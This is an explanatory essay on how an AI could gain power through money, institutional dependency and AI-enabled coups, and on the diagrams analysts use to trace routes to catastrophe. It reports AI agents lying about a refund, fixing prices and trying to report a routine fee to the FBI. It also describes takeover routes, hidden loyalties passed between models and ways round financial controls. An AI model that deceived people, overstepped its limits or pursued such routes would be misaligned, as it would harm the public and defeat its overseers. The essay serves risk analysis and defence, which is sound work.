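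It is harder to judge whether an AI could gain power through threats. An AI that depends on people would ruin itself by killing them, so a government might not believe its threat to do so. But nuclear deterrence has relied for decades on threats that would ruin whoever carried them out, and governments have seldom wanted to test them.

While AI still depends on human workers, accidents and deliberate misuse by people seem more likely to cause a biological catastrophe than an AI's plan to take over. That could change without any advance in biology. If robots came to need fewer hours of human help to keep power stations and chip plants running, that would be a warning that an AI was losing its main reason to keep people alive.

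## Money and control of financial systems

As long as an AI depends on people to run power stations and chip plants, paying them may be the easiest way to get their work. Most of them already work for money, and few ask where their employer's money comes from.

Holding money, directing other people's money and controlling the systems that move money are three different things. Someone with £500 in cash can spend it on anything for sale. The manager of a £500 million pension fund directs far more, but only into investments that the fund's rules allow, and the trustees can replace the manager. The engineers who run a card network may own very little, yet they could stop millions of people from paying by card. In June 2018, a faulty switch at a Visa data centre caused about 5.2 million card payments to fail across Europe in ten hours.

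Money has no physical effect until somebody accepts it in exchange for goods, labour or access. An AI with a million pounds still can't hire a crane if the owner refuses the job. A bank can also hold the payment, and a court can freeze the account. Even a state with nuclear weapons can run into this limit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, which Russia still owned but could not spend. Russia continued the war because it had other income and its own arms factories, which a new AI would not have.

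### What agents can buy

Personal agents can already shop through their users' accounts, usually with the user's approval, and card companies are now building payment services for them. Mastercard wants shopping agents to use tokenised versions of people's chosen cards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A token is a substitute card number that the bank or network can cancel without replacing the card. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa released a new version of Visa CLI in November. Visa CLI is a wallet for AI agents that uses payment credentials to verify them. These credentials presumably tie each agent to a customer whom a bank has already checked.

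PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting towards whoever decides what the software may do. Companies run by people would therefore keep the power to block an AI's payments. But those companies generally earn a fee when a payment goes through and nothing when they refuse one.

Agents can also use digital assets such as bitcoin. A digital-asset wallet is essentially a secret key, and whoever has the key can send the assets, even if someone else legally owns them. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, and people who found it entertaining later sent it tokens that were for a time worth millions. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet, so the chatbot still needed a person to spend the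 money.

| Means of payment | Who can block it | Undoing it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Cardholder, bank, card network, seller | The bank can often reverse the charge |
| Bank transfer | Account holder, either bank | Usually takes the recipient's consent or a court order |
| Digital token with an issuer | Holder of the key, often the issuer | The issuer can often freeze the tokens but not recover the goods |
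| Digital asset without an issuer | Holder of the key | Rarely possible unless the recipient agrees |

Even the last row has exceptions. In 2016 most users of the Ethereum network agreed to rewrite its records to undo the theft of about $50 million, but it took them about a month.

### Who owns an agent's money

An AI system is not a legal person in Britain or the United States, so it cannot own anything. The money in an agent's account belongs to the person or company that holds the account. Nearly every American state has adopted a law that lets software make contracts that bind its user, even if no human looked at the terms. A supplier can therefore sell to an agent and bill its user. If an escaped agent earned money with no user behind it, courts would have little precedent for deciding who owned the money.

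Companies are legal persons, and scholars disagree about whether software could in effect run one by itself. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already allows it. A founder could set up a limited liability company, bind it in the founding agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), accepted the argument and found it alarming, because nobody can imprison a program. LoPucki also doubted that governments would close this loophole, since they compete to register companies.

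Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislators wrote these laws for companies with human members, and that courts would be unlikely to accept Bayern's reading. The model American statute dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days, although Bayern thinks the founding agreement can override this. Scherer seems more likely to be right about what a judge would do. But the dispute may matter less than it seems, because a human director can legally approve whatever the software recommends, which gives the software most of the same power.

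### Agents in business

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, has published several experiments in which the agents ran small businesses. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), each model managed a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with $2,218 on average, while the one human tester ended with $844. Every model also failed badly in some runs. In one, Claude tried to report a routine $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

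Anthropic and Andon Labs then let a later Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model chose the stock, found suppliers and set prices, and people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked.

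By December 2025, with newer models and better tools, the shop had mostly stopped losing money and had opened branches in New York and London. But the models running it were still easy to mislead. They were ready to agree on a future price for a large quantity of onions until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. A similar machine at The Wall Street Journal lost hundreds of dollars after journalists talked it into giving things away, including a PlayStation.

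In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year. Andon Labs reported that the model also fixed prices with competitors and falsely told a customer that it had sent a refund. AI models may therefore be getting harder to fool faster than they are becoming more honest.

These sums are far too small to help an AI take over a country. The more important result is that real suppliers sold goods to the agent. However, a known company backed the shop and its bank account, so the experiments did not test whether anyone would do business with an AI acting on its own.

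### The flash crash

A program that trades for a large fund can move far more money than any shop, and such programs have gone wrong before. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official findings on the crash of 6 May 2010. At 2.32 that afternoon, with American markets already falling, a mutual fund's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 share index.

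The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another, which raised the volume. The program therefore sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep what it was selling. Orders to buy the contracts fell from $6 billion that morning to $58 million, and the price fell 5% in four and a half minutes.

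At 2.45 the exchange's system automatically paused trading for five seconds, which stopped the fall. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The contracts then began to recover without anyone switching off the fund's program, which kept selling until 2.51.

Trading in individual shares broke down next. Many firms' systems shut down automatically, buyers disappeared, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By three o'clock the disruption was mostly over, and the main indices closed about 3% down. There is no single figure for the losses, because one trader's loss was usually another's gain.

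That evening the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices that differed by more than 60% from those at 2.40 pm. Sales at half price fell short of that threshold, so they stood. American prosecutors later said that a trader working from a house in suburban London had contributed to the crash by manipulating the same futures. The trader pleaded guilty in 2016.

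### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had no system of its own to pause trading automatically. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American markets regulator, describes how a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the part of that code that recognised when a trading order was complete no longer worked.

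When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the server kept filling customers' orders after they were complete. In 45 minutes, 212 small orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

An internal system at Knight had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior people saw the positions growing as soon as trading began but couldn't tell where the trades were coming from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began making the same mistake. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

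The damage ended when Knight stopped sending orders. IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market* reports that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight therefore had to bear most of the loss. In a statement posted by the law firm CMS (2012), Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said measures introduced after the flash crash had helped, including automatic halts in individual shares and clearer rules on cancelling trades.

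Exchanges could cancel trades after both failures because the trades were still only entries in their records. At the time, shares and money changed hands three working days after an American share trade. Since 2024, this has taken one working day. Trades in many digital assets settle in seconds or minutes, and a delivery of physical goods, such as cement, is harder to reverse than either kind of trade.

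Neither program gave anyone lasting power. Both moved prices sharply in ways their owners had not chosen and could not direct, and Knight's nearly destroyed the firm. An AI could threaten a similar disruption, but the disruption would probably also reduce the value of the AI's own assets.

### What the authorities say

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee suggested in April 2025 that a trading AI might learn that it makes more money during a crisis, and then act in ways that make a crisis more likely without being asked to. This would be a financial form of power-seeking, even if the AI's only goal was profit. The committee had not observed this behavior.

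Officials mostly worry about more familiar problems. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities around the world, has warned about financial firms' reliance on a few technology suppliers (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB issues fourth AI report*, 2025). If many firms used the same model, they might all try to sell at once. In a letter published in August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern (FSB, 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) worry more about how fast and how widely AI can find weaknesses than about new kinds of attack.

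In a Cambridge survey, 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported actively using AI agents, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Firms use them for jobs such as fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that banks remain more cautious about letting AI make core financial decisions. AI therefore controls much less money for now than the 52% figure might suggest.

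Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that in October the Financial Stability Board said firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. That would suit a large loan or an unusual transfer, but not trading at the speed of Knight Capital's server, which made about 1,500 trades a second. At that speed only an automatic limit can work, and someone has to connect it beforehand.

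### Freezes, identity checks and trading halts

Freezing an account is the strongest of these defences, because it is quick and easy to reverse. It works best against an AI that keeps a lot of money in one place or makes a few very large purchases. But it blocks only money the AI has not yet spent. If the AI has already bought machines and paid six months' rent on a warehouse, someone has to go there to stop the operation.

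A real director who lets an AI run everything in a company will pass a bank's identity checks, just as they would pass the checks for renting chips. But American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. This makes it hard for a company with no people to get an account, and if the company does have a person, the authorities have someone to question.

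Trading halts can stop a price from collapsing, but they don't prevent ordinary purchases. They also require an exchange that can impose them, and some digital assets trade around the clock in many places at once, so no single exchange can halt all trading in them.

North Korea is probably the best evidence of how much money can get past financial controls. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to its government stole about $1.5 billion in digital assets from the exchange Bybit, and investigators froze only a small part of it. UN experts have said that such thefts help pay for the country's weapons. But North Korea also has territory, factories, an army, and a government that can order people to build things. An AI with the same $1.5 billion would still have to hire thousands of people and keep them working long enough to matter, without any of their banks or governments becoming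 suspicious.

An advanced AI would have a better chance of moving money undetected if banks already used it to screen payments. Banks use AI to look for suspicious payments because there are far too many payments for people to check, and a person may never see one that the software approves.

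## Institutions that come to depend on AI

A bank that uses AI to screen its payments can legally switch the AI off at any time. But if it has laid off most of its investigators, it would have to either let suspicious payments through or delay millions of legitimate ones.

Institutional dependency occurs when an organisation could legally withdraw an AI system but cannot do so without unacceptable loss. In ordinary use, withdrawal is only a nuisance, as when an office gives up its AI note-taker and goes back to writing its own minutes. Dependency also differs from capture by force, in which somebody prevents withdrawal, for example by locking staff out of their computers. A dependent organisation keeps all its legal powers over the AI, and nobody has to threaten it.

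Whether an institution finds it unacceptable to withdraw an AI system depends on the reason for doing so. A hospital that would never give up its records system to save money might shut it down within minutes if the system began mixing up prescriptions. Dependency therefore protects an AI best when suspicions about it are weak or disputed, as they are likely to be if it seems to work well.

### Three questions to ask

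An organisation depends on an AI system if switching to a substitute would take longer than the organisation can manage without the system. One can judge how dependent it is by asking whether it has a working substitute, whether its staff still have the skill to use that substitute, and how long the switch would take.

#### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects business computers from attack, and the computers that installed it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but the effects were large because many critical services used the product. The outage showed how organisations cope when they suddenly lose systems they rely on, although no AI agent was involved.

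In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) checked from outside whether the online services of 2,232 American hospitals were responding. They found disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing health records and scans and for monitoring unborn babies. About 58% of hospital services recovered within six hours, but 7.8% were down for more than 48 hours. The researchers could not tell how well staff managed during the disruptions or whether any patients were harmed.

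Repairs were slow because somebody had to work on each computer directly. After five days, more than 97% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online, according to CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports about 99% after ten days. The CBS News article also cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies over $5 billion.

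These are the times it took to restore the old systems with their makers' help. Replacing a system that an organisation no longer trusted could take much longer. Cyberattacks are a closer comparison, because a hospital that has been attacked cannot assume its machines are safe to restart. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures, the hospital stays on them for more than 24 days on average.

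Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, could fall back on paper when the CrowdStrike outage crashed 45,000 of its computers. But its head of preparedness, Paul Biddinger, guessed that perhaps half the staff had never really worked on paper, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Doctors were used to software that prompted them for each detail of a prescription. Laboratory staff had to phone each doctor with results, and a hospital runs thousands of tests a day.

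The hospital system still uses its main system but has since become less dependent on it. It has added prompts to its paper forms. Each clinical area also has computers that save the most important records and work without a network, and the hospital trains staff to use them.

#### A hospital, a bank and a ministry

Suppose a hospital uses AI to read scans, a bank uses it to screen payments, and a ministry uses it to decide benefit claims. The answers in this table are rough judgements about a typical case after several years of heavy use.

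| Question | Hospital | Bank | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a working substitute? | Doctors can read the most urgent scans | Simple rules can hold large or unusual payments, along with many honest ones | Officials can decide claims, if enough of them remain |
| Do staff still have the skill? | Yes, if they regularly read scans without AI | Partly, if investigators still handle difficult cases | Perhaps not, if it has stopped training new officials |
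| How long would the change take? | Hours for urgent cases, months or more for the rest | Days for simple rules, a year or more for a new system | Years |

The CrowdStrike outage also hit large banks and American government systems, but Tully and colleagues measured only hospitals. The British bank TSB is a better guide to how long a bank needs to change systems. It moved its customers to a new system in April 2018 after years of preparation. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts, and normal service did not return until December.

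How quickly the ministry could replace the AI with officials depends on how many experienced ones it has kept. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it receives six million claims a year and each official can decide 1,000, so it needs 6,000 officials. If each experienced official can train two recruits a year, the number triples annually. With 600 experienced officials, the ministry would need just over two years to replace the AI. With 60, it would need just over four. Few governments could leave people without benefits for that long, so the ministry would probably keep the AI running while it recruited, even if it doubted the AI's decisions.

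### Gradual disempowerment

If most important institutions became this dependent, the result could be passive loss of control across a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known version of this argument. It consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
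2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought to function.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people's influence weakens, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Failures spread between institutions, since a company with more economic power, for example, can get rules changed in its favour.
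6. If the drift goes far enough everywhere, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. It also needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to a rentier state, which gets its income from something like oil and so needs less from its citizens, and is often less responsive to them.

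Norway complicates this comparison because it has earned enormous sums from oil and remains a democracy. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, so strong institutions may survive when a government no longer depends on its taxpayers. But Norway's government still needs people to teach, nurse and serve in the army, so the country doesn't show what would happen if a government needed almost nobody.

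People could also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, points out that human workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even while people are still involved in it.

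Sienicki and Sienicki call the result permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. This can happen even if they keep their formal authority, and even if each decision that led there was reasonable.

### Owners, voters and resistance

One objection is that people would still own the AI. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI-run companies to pay their profits to shareholders, as companies do now, even if the shareholders don't understand the business. Some shareholders would then be very rich and could choose how to spend the money. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few humans end up with most of the power.

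David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the owners might be a small group who produced nothing and decided nothing, in an economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. It isn't clear that anyone would keep respecting their property rights. Duvenaud compares them to figurehead kings who own everything in name only. But keeping humans alive would take very little of such an economy's resources, so he doesn't think their loss is inevitable.

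The comparison with kings partly supports the objection. English kings lost their power through war and revolution as well as by drifting into irrelevance. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I, who was beheaded in 1649, and James II fled during a revolution in 1688. If AI systems had to fight the owners for their property, the process would look much more like an ordinary takeover.

Another objection is that people would still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by saying that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The LessWrong commenter asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end policies that starve people for the benefit of AI.

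Kulveit and colleagues reply that such answers rely on one institution to protect another. Property rights need courts and police to enforce them. Elections need officials who carry out the result and voters who can find out what is happening. If all of these rely on AI, none can be counted on to protect the others. This is a good reason not to rely on a single safeguard, but it does not show that they would all fail. A court and a newspaper can each rely heavily on AI and still have good reasons to expose the other's mistakes.

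Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding into catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest, political movements and people's dislike of being pushed. Jedlička expects serious conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives, because people act on what they expect to happen.

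Resistance to dependence on AI seems to have the best chance in the early stages, while institutions still need people. A strike by hospital staff or lorry drivers is powerful because others need their work, and it is much weaker if AI can replace them. But dependence may cause little visible harm in the early stages, which gives people less reason to resist. Conflict could also speed up adoption if governments responded by replacing workers they no longer trusted.

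#### Using AI to keep control

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. Humans can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that reliably did what people wanted might give them more control over events. For example, it could read every new regulation and tell voters which ones would cost them money. Davidson also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

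Kulveit and colleagues also want to use AI in this way, including as an advocate for people's interests. They would combine it with limits on AI's role in critical decisions, taxes on the income it produces, and measurements of how much influence people still have. Such measurements would help with Davidson's question, because people need to notice a problem while they can still act without losing too much.

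An AI that checks another AI's work is useful only if the two make different mistakes. If a ministry used one copy of a model to decide claims and another copy to review them, the reviewer could miss the first copy's mistakes. The ministry would do better to buy the reviewing model from another company and have officials decide a random sample of claims themselves, which would also keep them in practice.

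Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that AI does not offer the prospect of a bureaucracy without people. They see large AI models as a new way of organising relations between people, as markets and bureaucracies are, and think it a mistake to treat them as future agents. If they are right, people will keep a place in most institutions. But an institution can keep its staff and still depend on computers. The doctors in Massachusetts were all still in place when their computers crashed, but many had lost or never learned the older way of working.

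### Relying on the leading company

Checking AI with AI also makes institutions more dependent on whoever supplies it. Ajeya Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that defence against AI requires AI, and her argument applies to much more than armies. Software developers already need AI to find and fix weaknesses before others use AI to exploit them. Auditors may come to need it to catch fraud too fast and subtle for people to follow, and the public may need it to filter out propaganda. In each case, an institution that gave up AI would be vulnerable to anyone who still used it.

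A country can cope with this if it has a choice of suppliers. Cotra notes that the leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other and that their products are fairly interchangeable. That could change if AI greatly sped up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead and its AI makes its research ten times faster. In the three months its rival needs to reach the leader's current position, the leader would make as much progress as it previously made in 30 months.

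Other companies' AI might then be useless as a defence, and in Cotra's words, we could have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The leading company might also keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

A private arsenal seems implausible, because the company would need factories and test sites, and the government could send in troops as soon as it learned of them. Dependency is the greater worry, since a government would hesitate to raid a company that protected the government's computers. Keeping several companies at a similar level of AI capability would let the government switch suppliers, but Cotra thinks a closer race would leave the companies less time to make AI safe. Switching would also not remove a fault that all their models shared.

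### Coups that need few people

A company's leaders could also use such a position deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. Even dictators need people to fight, run offices and keep the economy going, but AI that surpassed the best human experts could make most of those people unnecessary.

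Leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Strikes and civil disobedience could later fail for the same reason.

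AI could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive might order a company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him or her, and those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors. Eventually some of these models could be running military systems that had passed every security test. Researchers have shown that a model can hide a goal until it has a chance to act on it, but nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence.

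Exclusive access to the most capable AI is dangerous even if the state itself uses little AI. A few officials or executives could use millions of copies of it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack the army's machines. They might not need to defeat the whole army, because some coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Loyal replacements and hidden loyalties both work only after institutions have deployed the AI, and they are most dangerous once nobody else can do its work. An army that kept enough trained soldiers, and weapons they could use without AI, would have a substitute for its robots and people who could refuse an order. Most armies still have plenty of such soldiers and weapons.

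A coup of this kind is not an AI takeover if humans remain in charge. The difference may be hard to see for outsiders, or even for the people who believe they are in charge.

| Outcome | Who holds power at first | How an AI could end up in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Officials and owners, at least formally | People lose every realistic way of changing what AI-run institutions do |
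| Dependence on one company | The company's leaders | Its AI stops obeying them, and no other AI is good enough to stop it |
| AI-enabled coup | The leaders of the coup | The AI was only pretending to be loyal |

Forethought considers the last case. Plotters who used an AI that was secretly pursuing its own goals might win, then lose power to the AI. By then they would have removed many of the people who could have helped them stop it.

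Forethought recommends that developers check their models for hidden loyalties and share their capabilities with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections but still thinks they could make the risk very low. Using several suppliers looks especially worthwhile because it also reduces ordinary dependency.

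### How quickly institutions change

All of this would take time if institutions adopted AI slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what the technology can do. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical fields.

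Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended AI research by itself, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote in their tests. This is some evidence against the sudden lead that Cotra fears, but a company could still gain a large lead from AI that made its human researchers much faster.

Institutions can come to depend on a technology within years rather than decades, as American hospitals did with electronic records. In 2008, about 9% of them had at least a basic system. By 2015, after the government had begun paying hospitals to adopt such systems, 84% did. A government that feared falling behind a rival could pay institutions to adopt AI in the same way.

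The committees, contracts and training that delay the adoption of AI will also delay its removal, so a ministry that took ten years to adopt it might need nearly as long to give it up. And the average pace of adoption is a poor guide to how quickly the few institutions that matter most for a coup will change. A country could be decades from automating its schools and still hand over much of its army to AI within a few years.

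Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For an institution that depends on AI, resilience would mean paying for a substitute before anyone needs it. Mass General Brigham's offline computers are a fairly cheap example. The ministry could have officials decide a tenth of all claims by hand. This would keep 600 people in practice, but it would look like a waste of money in every year that the AI worked.

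## Models that trace routes to catastrophe

Whether a ministry should pay 600 officials as a precaution depends partly on how likely it is to need them. An analyst can estimate this with a route model, which is a diagram or calculation rather than an AI model. The analyst names the steps of a route, shows which ones lead to which, and judges how likely or difficult each one is. For example, an insurer that can't say how likely thieves are to steal a painting may still know how often alarms fail and how often guards fall asleep.

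A route model also keeps evidence for one step from being mistaken for evidence for all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own argument. The intrusion at Hugging Face proved that AI agents can break into a company's servers, but it is not evidence that they could run a power station.

### Scenarios and fault trees

The simplest route model is a scenario, a single story told step by step. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws flowcharts for six risks, reducing each story to a hazard, an event and a consequence, and suggests where people could intervene. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is that it displaces human workers, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Each chart follows one example and has no probabilities, and the one for sudden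 takeover is based on a work of fiction.

Other researchers quantify the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for assessing the risk of cyberattacks by estimating how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. If criminals attacked a firm 20 times a year, succeeded 5% of the time and did £100,000 of damage with each successful attack, the firm should expect to lose £100,000 a year. Experts then estimate how much AI would change each number.

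Cyberattacks are common enough that we have records of them, but we have none of AI takeovers. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that each kind of AI catastrophe, such as a power grid failure or a military escalation, has its own causes and perhaps its own range of losses, which nobody knows. Figures for one kind may therefore be a poor guide to another.

A fault tree covers many scenarios at once. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards to what could cause it. If an AND gate joins the conditions, all of them must hold for the disaster to happen, while if an OR gate joins them, one is enough. A 1975 American study of nuclear reactors was the first to use fault trees on a large scale, according to Jackson and colleagues. It also used event trees, which trace what could follow from a first failure, such as a loss of cooling water.

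Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that becomes far more intelligent than people by repeatedly improving itself. For a catastrophe to occur, six conditions must all hold:

- Such an AI is possible.
- People build the AI that starts the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
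- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because too much was uncertain. In two places they did not know which gate to use, and that choice can matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose an AI has two safety measures, and each independently fails 20% of the time. If either measure is enough to keep the AI safe, safety fails only when both measures fail, which happens 4% of the time. If both are needed, safety fails when at least one of them fails, which happens 36% of the time.

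Nearly all the physical steps of a takeover fall under the third condition. Barrett and Baum divide it by how the AI improves and whether it escapes, but not by how it would get money, factories or weapons. In their tree, an uncontained superintelligence simply gains the advantage.

### Attack graphs and control structures

*Attack graphs for AI takeover* (Morgan S, LessWrong, 28 November 2026) proposes borrowing a type of diagram from computer security. Each point in an attack graph is a subgoal, and the arrows show which subgoals make others possible. If an AI had three options at each of five stages, there would be 243 possible routes, but a graph could show them all with 15 points. Defenders could then look for points that many routes pass through.

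Morgan S also distinguishes an AI's ability from the equipment it starts with. An AI already in charge of military hardware would have fewer steps left before it could take over, and would need less skill to complete them. Tests of ability alone therefore can't show when a takeover becomes possible.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) focuses on the people who are supposed to be in control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett who worked on the fault tree.) The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then maps who controls what and how they find out what is happening. The analyst then looks for control actions that would be unsafe and works out what could cause them.

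A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and recent failures provide examples of most of them.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts when they need to | OpenAI's staff on call received an alert in June 2026 but let the test continue |
| Somebody acts when they do not need to | Knight Capital's staff removed the new software from seven servers that were working |
| The action comes at the wrong time | OpenAI shut down the models involved in the intrusion four days after its own alert |
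| The action lasts too long or not long enough | A power cut ends before a data centre's generators run out of fuel |

STPA can reveal dangers even when no part of a system is broken. For example, staff may respond correctly to every alarm and still be too late, because the agent finishes before they have read the alarm. Barrett and colleagues expect timing to be an especially hard problem, since AI can act much faster than people.

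Their analysis covers people supervising a system that contains an AI, but not groups of AIs working together. They also leave open whether the method would work for a superintelligence, which people might be unable to control at all. In that case, they suggest, designers could at least learn from the analysis that they should not build it.

Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. Two groups that model the same risk differently may therefore struggle to compare their results.

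### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Some disasters happen only if several conditions hold together, and others happen if any one of several does. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls models of these two kinds conjunctive and disjunctive. Suppose a route has six independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance that all six succeed is

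$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

Now suppose that an AI has five independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

A route can be unlikely even if each of its steps is fairly easy, because every step has to succeed. Steckler's argument that the obstacles to takeover compound relies on this. But a disaster can be fairly likely even if no single route to it is, because only one route has to succeed. Most real cases require both calculations, since there are several routes and each has several steps.

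Steps are seldom independent, however. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%, reasoning that Trump had to get through six stages with roughly an even chance at each. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove an estimate wrong, but a candidate who survives the early stages gains supporters and loses rivals, which makes the later stages easier.

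The steps of an AI's route could all depend on a single ability, such as deception. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be a good deceiver, which succeeds at each of six steps 90% of the time, or a poor one, which succeeds 10% of the time. Each step then has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying the six chances together gives less than 2%. But the chance that all six succeed is about 27%, because a good deceiver gets through all of them 53% of the time.

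Links can also lower the chance of success. Stealing a large sum would help an AI buy equipment, but it might also alert the police and make every later step harder. The table shows how much the answers could change even if the chance of each step and route stayed the same.

| Relationship | All six steps succeed (50% each) | At least one of five routes succeeds (2% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 9.6% |
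| All succeed or fail together | 50% | 2% |
| Interfere with each other as much as possible | 0% | 10% |

If the same ability helps with every step and every route, an analyst who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance that each route succeeds and overestimate how much extra routes add to the total risk. The first error could be much larger than the second.

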